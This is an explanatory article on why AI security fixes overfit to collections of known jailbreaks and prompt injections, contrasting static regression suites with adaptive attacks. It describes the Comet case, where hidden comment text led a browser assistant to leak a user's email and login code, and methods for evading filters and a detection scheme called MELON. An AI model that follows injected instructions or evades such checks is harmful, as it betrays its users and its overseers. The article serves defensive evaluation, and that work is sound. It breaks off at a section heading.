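# Overfitting of AI security fixes to known attack collections

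## Known attacks, regression suites and the fixes made against them

Companies that build products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, keep collections of attacks that have worked against those products. Engineers change the product until these attacks fail, then rerun the whole collection after every later change to catch old weaknesses that return. This practice also encourages engineers to tune the product to the collection. A product tuned this way can block every collected attack but still be vulnerable to an altered version of one. This is an example of what machine-learning researchers call overfitting, where a system does well on the examples used to develop it but badly on new ones.

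### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to give help its developer has forbidden. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies jailbreaks as direct attacks, meaning that the system's user carries them out. It lists overcoming a model's refusals as a typical aim.

Prompt injection is text that overrides a system's intended instructions. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for AI models sold as online services, sorts injections by the boundary they cross. In a direct injection, users override the developer's instructions to the model. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the application will later retrieve, without having to use the application. Google lists emails, documents and calendar invites as possible carriers. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking because the user carries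 out both, but "jailbreak" refers to the goal of getting forbidden help, while "direct injection" refers to the method.

Indirect injection is harder to defend against than jailbreaking. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that a system can simply refuse a jailbreak, because the request itself is harmful. Under indirect injection, the user has asked for something legitimate, and the system needs the email or web page that carries the attack in order to do it. If the system stops work, it prevents the harm but fails the user. Tests of indirect injection therefore need to measure both whether the system completed the attacker's task and whether it completed the user's.

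### Attack corpora and attack success rates

An attack corpus is a collection of attack inputs that have worked against some AI system, and some of these collections are public. *From Models to Services* cites a study of 1,405 jailbreak prompts that researchers gathered from real use. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak defense, uses 582 ready-made attack prompts from JailbreakBench, 390 from JailbreakHub and 2,600 from CodeAttack in its tests.

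Counts like these can overstate variety. The 390 JailbreakHub prompts, for instance, come from combining jailbreak templates with a list of harmful questions. Thousands of texts can share one attack strategy, meaning the way an attack works rather than its wording. He and colleagues give the example of an injection that works by claiming the user's task is already complete, which can be phrased in many ways.

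Companies also build private collections of attacks. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central catalog of attacks found by red teamers (staff who attack the product under controlled conditions), generated by software, submitted by outside researchers through a reward program, or published by others. Google's staff reproduce each new attack, check it for duplicates, label it by technique and impact, and assign someone to deal with it.

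Researchers usually measure how well such attacks work by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked test cases in which the attacker's goal is reached. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) note in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that the field has no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some researchers count any response that avoids an explicit refusal, others require a substantive attempt to answer, and others require a response that fulfils the harmful purpose. The same responses can therefore yield very different rates depending on the definition.

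An attack success rate means little unless the tester states how many attempts each case allowed. If an attack works on one try in ten and the tries are independent, an attacker who can try ten times succeeds about 65% of the time. Testing the same requests without a jailbreak also helps show how much the jailbreak adds. When Maple and colleagues tested eight models with freely downloadable weights, 18.65% of responses to jailbreak prompts were unsafe, compared with 11.08% of responses to the same requests without a jailbreak.

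### One finding, from discovery to release

In July 2025, researchers at the browser maker Brave found that Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant, was vulnerable to indirect injection. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes the demonstration. A user asked the assistant to summarize a Reddit post, and the assistant followed instructions hidden in one of the comments. It looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's account page, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment. Anyone who read the reply could have taken over the user's Perplexity account. The attack worked because Comet passed page text to its model without separating it from the user's request.

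Braintrust's *LLM red teaming* (2026) details the usual way for a product team to handle a finding like this one. Braintrust sells software for running red-team tests, and its guide offers no measurements of how much they help. The team first stores the attack exactly as the tester sent it, including whitespace, along with the conversation, retrieved page and tool responses that contributed to it. The team then records what the product should have done, which here is to summarize the page and go nowhere else.

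The test case also needs a scoring rule. When a failure leaves a recognizable trace, an exact check is enough. This case fails if the email address or the login code appears in anything the assistant posts. Other failures, such as revealing a secret in paraphrase, leave no fixed trace. For those, Braintrust recommends having a second language model grade responses against a written rubric, after the team has compared its grades with human ones.

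The team runs the case on the unfixed product to get a baseline, applies a fix, and runs it again along with every older case. These cases form the regression suite, a growing set of tests, here drawn from an attack corpus, that the team reruns after every change to check that old failures have not returned. Braintrust suggests blocking a release if any safety-critical case fails, even if the overall pass rate looks fine. Once every case passes, the team ships the release and keeps the attack in the suite permanently. Giskard's *From Red-Team Finding to Regression Test*, the tutorial for another testing tool, applies much the same process to a deliberately weak support bot.

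Rerunning a regression suite is a good way to catch changes to a language-model product that undo a fix without anyone noticing. A new model version may respond differently to an old instruction, or an engineer tidying a long prompt may delete a sentence without knowing that it was there for security. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes an automatic rerun whenever the model or its provider changes, whenever engineers edit the prompt templates or change how retrieved documents are ranked, and after any major update to the documents.

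Perplexity first patched the Comet vulnerability on July 27, 2025, two days after Brave reported it, but a retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. A final test on August 13 indicated that the vulnerability was fixed. Chaikin and Sahib published the finding on August 20 and later added, as a correction, that further testing had shown Perplexity still had not fully mitigated this kind of attack. The episode shows that a fix can pass a final test and still leave a system vulnerable. It does not prove that Perplexity had fitted its fix to one particular text, because Chaikin and Sahib do not describe how the later tests differed from the one on August 13.

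### Four kinds of fix

A team with a confirmed attack in hand has four broad options, and the Google process that Gavish describes uses all of them.

The easiest fix is to change the instructions the model reads, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Google's engineers revise the system instructions, the standing text that a developer supplies to the model, and score each revision against agreed measures of effectiveness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defenses, describes several versions of this approach. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content so that the model does not lose track of it. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to set trusted text apart. RPO uses an optimization program to find protective wording that works against earlier attacks, so the resulting prompt is a direct product of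 an attack corpus.

Another fix is to train the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. In adversarial training, the model is trained on attacks so that it learns to resist them. For indirect injection, He and colleagues describe StruQ, which trains the model to act on contaminated content as it would on clean content. Another method, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer the response that serves the user over the one that serves the attacker. Changing the weights can have wide side effects. For example, a model rewarded only for the final outcome may learn to abandon the user's task whenever something in the data looks suspicious.

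A guardrail filter is a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs and blocks what it classifies as harmful, without changing the model or its instructions. The user then sees a stock refusal. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters. One is proprietary, and the developers of the other three each fine-tuned a small language model on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Filters are easy to add to an existing product, but stricter ones also block more legitimate requests.

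The remaining option is to restrict what the system may do, whatever the model produces. Gavish lists user confirmation, URL sanitization, and rules about which tools the system may use in sequence. Chaikin and Sahib recommend that a browser ask the user right before it sends an email, regardless of what the assistant had planned, and that the assistant hold as few permissions as possible. Such restrictions can stop an attack that has not been detected. Google's engineers also use the same configuration system for quick "point fixes", such as a pattern rule that blocks a particular string. They can deploy one faster than they can retrain a model, but a pattern rule depends entirely on wording, so it is more like a filter than a confirmation step.

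### Static and adaptive attacks

Testers can try any of these fixes against two very different opponents. A static attack is a pre-written attack that the tester sends without adjusting it to the target's responses. An adaptive attack is one that somebody has fitted to the target, and the word "adaptive" has caused some confusion because two research communities use it differently. He and colleagues separate the two senses:

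- A defense-adaptive attacker knows how the defense works and designs the attack around it. This is the older usage in machine learning.
- An iterative-adaptive attacker sends an attempt, observes what the system does, revises the attempt and sends it again. This is the usage in computer security.

An attacker can be defense-adaptive, iterative-adaptive, or both. Someone who reads a filter's documentation and writes a single message to get past it is only defense-adaptive. A program with no information about the filter that rewrites its message two hundred times, keeping whatever gets closer to success, is only iterative-adaptive. He et al. assume an attacker who is both, with knowledge of the system's architecture, input format and defense, and the ability to query the system repeatedly. Security researchers have long assumed an informed attacker, a practice Nasr et al. trace to the cryptographer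 Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883.

A regression suite is static. Some of its cases may have begun as adaptive attacks that a skilled tester spent hours revising, but the tester fitted them to the product as it stood before the fix. After the team changes the product, the suite only replays the stored text. Much published research has worked the same way. Nasr and colleagues complain that it has become common to evaluate defenses on fixed sets of old attack prompts, which worked against some earlier model when they were published.

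### Overfitting and the question it raises

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on a thousand emails, half of them spam, and all the spam advertises watches. The filter can score perfectly on those emails by learning that the word "watch" means spam, but it will then let through advertisements for pills and block a message from a jeweler. The training score won't show this problem. The standard precaution is to score the filter on emails kept out of training, but this helps only if those emails include spam for other products.

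The spammers in this example did not change what they sent, but an attacker looks for inputs that the defense misses. Nasr and colleagues argue that a system overfitted to known cases can still be partly useful in other areas of machine learning, but that in security a defender cannot count on attackers to stay near those cases. Maple and colleagues keep the attacks in their benchmark secret so that developers cannot optimize for that set instead of improving robustness.

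Practitioners see the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Jailbreaker*, written for the security firm SpecterOps, Gupta (2026) describes adjusting a prompt or adding a guardrail and watching the model improve for a while, until a slightly different prompt brings the same failure back. He thinks most people in the field still judge such changes largely by intuition. A regression suite replaces intuition with a repeatable result, but that result covers only the attacks in the suite and leaves open what a team can infer about others.

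## Why a fix can pass every listed test and leave the weakness open

A team that works from a regression suite stops when every case passes. Many changes could achieve this, but only some remove the weakness that made the attacks work. The test results are the same either way, so the team tends to end up with whichever change was easiest to make or, if it trains a model, easiest for the model to learn.

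### How a fix comes to fit the list

A browser assistant's test suite might contain 40 web comments that each claim, in slightly different words, that the assistant has finished the user's task and should now send the user's private data somewhere.

The crudest fix is to block the exact strings. An engineer writes a rule that rejects any page containing one of the 40 comments, and the suite's ASR drops to 0%. A translation of one of those comments, or a copy with a few letters swapped, may still work. The engineer can widen the rule by scoring how similar incoming text is to the stored comments and blocking anything above a threshold. That catches light edits, but a comment that makes the same false claim in the style of a delivery notice may share hardly any words with the 40 and score too low to block.

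Changes to the model's instructions can be just as narrow. Nasr and colleagues found that a carefully tuned prompt can block a fixed set of attacks, but they saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without such prompts. One attack beat Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, by presenting the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could fulfill that request. Repeating the request gave the model no reason to skip that step.

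A guardrail filter can fit the list by learning what known attacks look like. Training favors any feature that separates the collected attacks from ordinary pages, and the easiest features to find are often superficial. Many known attacks come from a few templates, give orders in an urgent tone, or mention the model's earlier instructions, which ordinary pages seldom do. A classifier that relies on these features may let through an attack written as a dull office memo and block a news article about prompt injection, like the spam filter that learned the word "watch". In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, one attack that got past a filter from the firm Protect AI read like a routine company policy on rescheduling meetings, and the policy required deleting a file.

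Further training of the model has the same problem. If a team's 5,000 attack texts use only three strategies, the model can get full marks by learning to resist those three, so the collection is closer to three examples than to 5,000 as a guide to new attacks. In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's paper on a model trained to generate attacks, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual training collections are small enough for models to overfit quickly to their patterns. StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions that arrive inside data, seems to have failed this way. Most of the attacks that Nasr and colleagues used against it imitated system-level messages, so the model probably no longer treated them as data.

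Test results can also overstate a product's security when nobody has tuned it to the suite. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which can include published jailbreak collections and articles explaining them. A model may then refuse a famous prompt because that prompt was in its training data. If a team switches to a new model and the ASR on its public prompts falls from 20% to 2%, the new model could be more robust, or its training data could just have included more of those prompts. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because outsiders rarely know what a developer's training text contained. Results on attacks that the team found itself and never published are less likely to be affected.

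### Three gaps between the suite and real use

These causes all make the suite's ASR lower than the rate an attacker would achieve in practice. The difference has three parts: new wordings of the listed attacks, strategies that are not on the list, and searches for attacks that beat this defense. A team can estimate each part by running progressively harder tests on the same patched product. The figures below are invented.

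| Test | ASR | Increase over the previous test |
|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | 0% | |
| New wordings of the listed attacks | 6% | 6 points |
| Strategies not on the list | 35% | 29 points |
| Adaptive search against this defense | 90% | 55 points |

The three increases add up to 90 points. The 6-point gap suggests that the fix does not depend much on exact wording, so string blocking is probably not the main problem. The 29-point gap comes from strategies that the team had not collected, and a more varied corpus might reduce it. The remaining 55 points come from an attacker who keeps trying attacks on this product until one works. A team that tested only rewordings would report an ASR of 6% and miss 84 of the 90 points.

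This subtraction only makes sense if every test uses the same attacker goals, scoring rule and number of attempts per case. Suppose the tester sent each new-strategy attack once but gave the adaptive search five attempts per case. If every attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, five attempts without any adaptation would succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵), and repetition alone would explain nearly all of the 55 points. If attacks instead always succeed on 35% of the cases and never on the other 65%, repetition adds nothing and all 55 points come from the search. Real products fall somewhere in between, so the tester has to allow equal attempts to find out how much the search contributes.

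Part of the last gap comes from knowing how the defense works, and Nasr and colleagues measured that part for a defense called MELON. MELON runs the model twice. The first run handles the user's request normally. In the second, MELON replaces that request with an instruction to summarize what the tools returned. If the model makes one of the same tool calls again, MELON treats the call as coming from injected text, since a summary shouldn't need it. An automated search without details of this design reached a 76% ASR. When the researchers supplied full details, the search found attacks that told the model to behave innocently if it was summarizing, and the ASR rose 19 points to 95%.

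In the invented example, someone who pastes in a published prompt will get close to the suite's rate, while someone willing to spend a day on the product may get close to 90%. The 90% is therefore not a forecast for the average attack. Nasr et al. accept that filters have practical value against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. How much the gaps matter to a company depends on which kind of attacker it expects.

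### Repairs that pass the supplied tests

Software researchers measured a similar gap in ordinary code. An automated program repair tool tries edits to a faulty program until it passes a given set of tests. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) ran such repaired programs on tests the tool had not used.

They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs, all written by students in an introductory course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's specification, and the researchers built the other, mostly with software, to exercise every branch of a model solution. In the main experiment, two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, tried to fix the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. GenProg repaired 59.9% of them and TrpAutoRepair 57.1%, counting a program as repaired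 if it passed every test the tool had used. The median repair from either tool passed 75.0% of the tests in the suite the tool had not used.

In one example, a student's function for returning the median of three numbers failed one of six generated tests. GenProg used those six tests to produce a version that passed all of them. The new code returned the third number in most cases where the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happened to be the median. Given 6, 2 and 8, the repaired function returns 8, although the median is 6. The repaired version passed five of the instructor's seven tests, one fewer than the student's original.

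When a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to lower its score on the independent suite than to raise it. Repairs generalized better when the tool had more tests to work from, and much better when those tests were based on the specification rather than generated by software. Trimming repairs to the smallest working edit made no difference, and having several repairs vote on each answer helped very little. The students also overfitted, even though they saw only how many tests their program passed. Their results did not differ significantly from the tools'.

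Le, Thung and colleagues later found overfitting in a different family of repair tools, which analyze what a program means instead of searching through edits. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that overfitting is unavoidable in principle wherever a test suite substitutes for a full specification. Developers of AI products have no full specification of harmful requests, so the argument seems to apply to them too.

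The comparison with AI security has limits. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that results from tiny student programs may not carry over to large software. Their independent tests were also fixed in advance, so the experiment resembles testing a fix on new wordings and new strategies, but not against an attacker who searches for failures. A 75% pass rate does not correspond to a 25% ASR, because an attacker who finds a single failing input can keep using it.

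### Patches that block one path

Attackers do search for ways around security patches in conventional software. Project Zero, a Google security team, began tracking zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Each year, Maddie Stone and her colleagues compared the detected cases with flaws already on record. Of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020, six were closely related to publicly disclosed flaws, according to Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*. Some needed only a line or two of changed code to work again. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, considered only two of the 58 zero-days detected in 2021 novel. For 2022, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counts 17 variants of known flaws among 41 zero-days, including eight variants of flaws that attackers had already exploited in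 2020 or 2021.

Stone calls a patch correct if it stops every way of exploiting the flaw, and comprehensive if it covers every place where the flaw occurs. She found that vendors often blocked only the path used by the sample exploit they had received, much like the engineer who blocks 40 strings.

In 2019, attackers exploited a flaw in a Windows printing program. A restricted program could send it a message and control what it copied in memory. In 2020, attackers exploited nearly the same flaw using a different type of message. Microsoft's patch that June replaced the memory addresses in the message with offsets, which changed how an attacker would trigger the flaw but did not remove it. After receiving a working trigger for the patched version, Microsoft released a more complete patch in January 2021, which checks that every copy stays inside the message's own memory, however the sender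 writes the message. The closest equivalent in an AI product is a restriction on actions, such as asking the user before sending any email.

The same records also show why regression suites are useful. Two of the 17 variants from 2022 were old flaws that had been patched and later came back. One was a Safari flaw that was fixed in 2013 and reintroduced by a change in 2016 (Stone, 2022). In 2019, Microsoft released an Internet Explorer patch that did not stop the original sample exploit. Rerunning the old attack can catch failures like these. In a mid-2022 update, Stone (2022) recommended regression tests alongside more thorough patching. She also urged vendors to find each flaw's root cause and look for similar flaws elsewhere before releasing a fix.

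These figures don't show how often patches fail. The 17 of 41 is a share of detected zero-days, while a failure rate would be a share of all patches that vendors released. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody detected or disclosed. Google suggests that the share of variants may have risen partly because defenders have become better at recognizing them.

The printing flaw also had a cause that engineers could find in the code and correct with a check on memory boundaries. A language model's tendency to follow instructions in a web page comes from its training as a whole, so there may be no line of code to correct. Advice to fix the root cause is therefore harder to follow in an AI product, except where engineers can limit what the system can do.

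### What a broader fix costs

Broadening a narrow fix to catch more variants risks blocking legitimate text, because subtle attacks resemble it. Nasr and colleagues judged that the filters they tested could not have flagged many of the successful attacks without significantly raising the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a filter wrongly blocks. That rate was already higher for filters than for the other defenses.

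Suppose an assistant reads 100,000 web pages a day, and 100 of them carry an attack. A narrow filter stops 40 of the attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless pages, or about 100. A broader filter stops 90 attacks but wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless pages, or about 2,000. Switching to the broader filter stops 50 more attacks a day and blocks about 1,900 more harmless pages, or about 38 for each extra attack stopped. If only 10 pages a day carried an attack, the broader filter would block about 380 more harmless pages for each extra attack stopped.

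Whether 38 is too many depends on the harm. A company might accept that many to prevent account takeovers, since a user who can't get a summary can usually open the page and read it. It probably wouldn't accept that many to stop attackers from tricking the assistant into writing a rude poem. The benefit may also shrink over time, because attackers who see that the broader filter blocked an attempt can try something else, while the users it wrongly blocks gain nothing.

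A regression suite made up only of attacks can't detect when a fix wrongly refuses legitimate requests. The broader filter gets a better score, and a product that refused every request would get a perfect one. To find wrongful refusals, a team has to run legitimate requests through the same fix, especially ones that look like attacks. For the browser assistant, these could include a user asking for the login code in their own inbox, or a student asking for a summary of an article about prompt injection. Asking the user to confirm an action avoids some wrongful refusals, because a legitimate request then needs an extra click instead of failing. But if the assistant asks too often, people may start to approve without reading.

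## How an adaptive attacker searches for a way through

While a regression suite only replays stored attacks, an adaptive attacker can use each result to write the next attempt. Nasr and colleagues reduce most attacks of this kind to a loop of four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score each candidate by sending it to the target and measuring how close it came to the attacker's goal.
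3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the candidates, or the method that produces them, and start again.

Suppose an attack gets the browser assistant to open the user's email but not to post anything. The test suite records a pass because no private data leaked, but the attacker has made progress and starts the next round from there. Replaying a list of known attacks performs only the scoring step of this search, and usually records only whether each attack succeeded.

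Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense shouldn't be called robust if any version of this loop defeats it. Surviving one version is much weaker evidence than failing one, because another version might still defeat the defense.

### Four ways to run the loop

Gradient-based attacks need the most access because the attacker must have the model's weights to compute a gradient, which shows how small changes to an input would change the model's output. The attacker's program uses the gradient to pick replacements for individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. It then scores each replacement by how likely the model is to produce the forbidden output with it. No halfway point exists between two tokens, so the program has to round each computed change to the nearest real token. The best-known method, GCG, optimizes a 20-token string in 500 steps of 512 queries each,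 or 256,000 queries in all.

Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks unreliable and used such an attack against only one of the 12 defenses they tested. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapted GCG, a gradient attack, to AI agents (models that can use tools such as email). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that such attacks are less effective against larger and newer models.

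Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by trial and error. The model writes an attack, a scoring program turns the target's reaction into a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward attacks more likely. The attacker doesn't need the target's weights, and a bare yes or no can serve as the reward. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attacker the method section of the paper describing each defense, and its reward often included the probability the target assigned to the desired output. The attacker made five attempts per session, revising after each, and ran 32 sessions per attack, for a total of 160 attempts.

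Training an adaptive attacker takes more resources than any other part of the search. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, reports that the published training schedule for an attacker called PISmith uses 44,800 attacks. The schedule pairs seven attacker tasks with 40 user tasks, makes 16 attacks per pair, and runs through the whole set ten times. PISmith and a similar attacker, RLHammer, both did better against nearly every defense when trained on their published schedules than with the smaller amount of training *AutoDojo* allowed in its main comparison. A defense tested only against the less-trained versions would have looked stronger than it was.

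Stopping the search early can mislead testers in the same way. The attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained scored poorly at first against Data Sentinel, a detector of injected instructions, then improved suddenly after finding a few attacks that partly worked. The reward can also be misleading. In tests of StruQ, the attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repeated text. The higher score was little evidence of how strong the defense was, so testers have to read some of the winning attacks as well as count them.

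Search-based attacks use a language model to rewrite candidate attacks, without training the model. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a program keeps a pool of earlier attempts and shows some of them to the rewriting model, along with the target's responses. It sorts the pool into categories by length and diversity and keeps the best attempt in each, which stops the search from settling on one idea too early. A second language model grades each response from 1 to 10, because a plain success-or-failure score can't separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt and would make the search little better than random guessing.

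This kind of search doesn't need access to the model's weights, and it takes few queries and little time. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries per case, but most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200. In the cases where the search succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense. *PIArena* (2026), a testing platform, starts its search from a library of known strategies. On a question-answering dataset, it needed fewer than two rounds on average against six of seven defenses, at about eight seconds per case, so an attack corpus is evidently useful to attackers too, as a starting point.

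Kurakin and colleagues run the search with 16 agents in eight teams. Each team starts from a different strategy, and the agents post notes for one another and can look up the best attacks found so far. Each agent gets 20 queries, for a total of 320.

Human testers need time and skill but no special access. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants did not know whether a defense was in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which is more than many real attackers would see. The researchers also ran the automated search on 29 of the scenarios. At least one participant succeeded on each of these, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the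 best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that human testing may be nearing its limit, because attacks from a large public competition have a success rate below 1% on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these were transfer attacks, which people wrote against other models and testers then reran on the new ones. The figure is close to a regression test result, and it doesn't show how well the same people would do if they could work on the new models directly.

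### What the attacker can see and afford

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the target. An attacker with full access has the weights and can compute gradients, as anyone can with a freely downloadable model. An attacker with access to output scores can send inputs and see the probability the model assigned to each possible output. An attacker with text-only access sees what an ordinary user sees. Gradient attacks normally need full access, while the other three methods can work from text alone.

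Products can reveal other information that helps an attacker. When Nasr and colleagues attacked guardrail filters, their search also received each filter's confidence score, which showed whether a rewrite was closer to getting past the filter. Kurakin and colleagues measured how much it helps to see the target's reasoning. With the same attacker and 150 queries per case, the attack success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash was 27% with the reasoning hidden and 39% with it visible.

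In a real indirect injection, an attacker who plants text in a stranger's inbox may never learn what the assistant did with it. But the attacker can often open an account on the same product and practice there, so a test that gives the attacker feedback is still realistic.

Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the defense and has plenty of computing power, because a weak attacker's failure doesn't show that a defense works. For example, Kurakin and colleagues turned off Gemini's outside defenses, such as filters, and had an attacker try to trigger a tool call unrelated to the user's request. When three Gemini Flash models played the attacker, none of them succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in any of 100 scenarios, with 150 queries for each. When Argon itself played the attacker, the attack success rate was 13%.

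A defense can still work against a strong attacker by making attacks require an impractical amount of computation. Encryption, for example, is secure in practice because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues object to defenses that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could beat in a day.

Companies may still want to know how much computation a successful attack takes, since not every attacker will pay for a day on a cluster. *Fair ASR* (2026) proposes plotting the attack success rate (ASR) against the number of calls an attacker may make to the target, instead of reporting it at a single limit. But two attacks with equal numbers of responses can differ greatly in computation, because one may also run gradient calculations or a second model, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*.

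### From cryptography to image classifiers

Cryptographers later formalized Kerckhoffs's assumption of an informed attacker. They typically define security against every possible attacker within stated limits on computation, so showing that known attacks fail is not enough to prove a system secure.

Machine-learning researchers faced the same issue with adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. Leading conferences published defenses for image classifiers, and other researchers regularly broke them with variations on simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues cite two papers on this history: *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues. They credit the 2018 paper with the lesson that an evaluation is convincing only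 if it includes strong adaptive attacks.

Attacks on image classifiers were easier to automate than attacks on language models. Gradient-based programs that needed little compute found weaknesses in classifiers far better than any person could, but the same programs were slow and needed a lot of compute on text. Researchers who did run automated attacks on language-model defenses often used generic ones with small budgets, and Nasr and colleagues judge the resulting evaluations worse than those of image classifiers a decade earlier.

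### How the number of tries changes the result

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure is more likely to succeed with more tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Tries | 1% chance per try | 0.1% chance per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
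| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 250 | 92% | 22% |
| 2,500 | almost 100% | 92% |

A fix that cuts the success rate of each try from 1% to 0.1% is a large improvement against someone who tries once. But a persistent attacker who had a 92% chance of succeeding at least once before the fix can get back to that chance by making ten times as many tries. Whether the fix helps against this attacker depends on how much each try costs and whether the product blocks accounts that keep failing.

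Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition by itself. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model with downloadable weights, without any jailbreak. None succeeded in their main benchmark, but when they sampled 100 responses to each request, a language model judge found at least one successful response for half of the requests.

Some of those successes may be grading errors, because each additional response gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as harmful, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one false success in 63% of sets of 100 safe responses. The same experiment had an ASR of 100% when scored by keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success.

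### Why real tries depart from the formula

A more general version of the formula does not assume that the tries are independent. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that try *i* succeeds given that every earlier try has failed. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is then 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). In practice, the result depends on whether these chances fall or rise as the attacker keeps trying.

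For the same average success rate per try, repeated attempts break fewer test cases when some cases are harder than others. Suppose an attack succeeds on 9.1% of tries against 10 of 100 test cases and on 0.1% of tries against the other 90. The average is still 1% per try. After 250 tries per case, the attack has broken nearly all of the 10 but only about 20 of the 90, so the attack success rate (ASR) is about 30%, instead of the 92% expected if every case had a 1% rate. Calculating from the average rate therefore overestimates what repetition alone achieves whenever cases differ in difficulty.

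*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the average success rate measured over many prompts can climb much more slowly than the simple formula implies, even when each prompt follows that formula exactly. If enough prompts have very small chances of success, the average follows a power law, in which each doubling of the tries shrinks the remaining shortfall by roughly the same proportion. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that jailbreak success follows a clean power law, which matters to anyone who measures 100 tries and wants to predict 1,000. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each request's chance of success as unknown and models how those chances vary. This is safer than assuming one value for all requests, but the prediction still depends on the model chosen.

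Tries can also repeat one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report finding this mistake in their own experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*. One of their attacks sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with its randomness turned off, so the 100 responses amounted to a single try. They turned the randomness up and reran everything. They recommend counting the distinct responses, but caution that a filter's stock refusals will be identical even when the test is sound.

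An attacker who learns from the target's responses becomes more likely to succeed. For example, an attacker might have a 1% chance of success on each of the first 20 tries, then learn from the responses which kind of request the target tends to follow, raising the chance to 5% per try. After 50 tries, this attacker has about an 82% chance of having succeeded at least once, compared with 39% for one who stayed at 1%.

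Wallace and colleagues compared the two approaches. They had a language model try to make another model break a higher-priority instruction, without training the attacker further. The attacker either made independent attempts or saw the results of each attempt before writing the next. The sequential attacker had a higher attack success rate for the same number of queries, especially when that number was large.

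The results for Gemini 4 Argon attacking itself also suggest that the attacker learns. The ASR was 13% after 150 queries and 34% after 320. If every scenario had the same fixed chance of success per query, 13% at 150 would imply about 26% at 320, and differences in difficulty between scenarios would lower that figure. With only 100 scenarios, some of the eight-point gap between the observed 34% and the predicted 26% could be luck.

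An attacker can also carry lessons from one case to the next. Kurakin and colleagues had Argon attack Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with an empty library of strategies. The ASR was 65% after 150 queries when the library stayed empty, and 95% when Argon added new strategies from successful attacks as it went. Testers who reset the attacker before every case will miss this effect, although a real attacker has no reason to discard strategies that worked.

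## Static and adaptive results for the same defenses

Testing the same defense against both static and adaptive attacks is the most direct way to measure how much a static test overstates its strength. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, published adaptive attacks on 12 defenses. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

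### The twelve defenses

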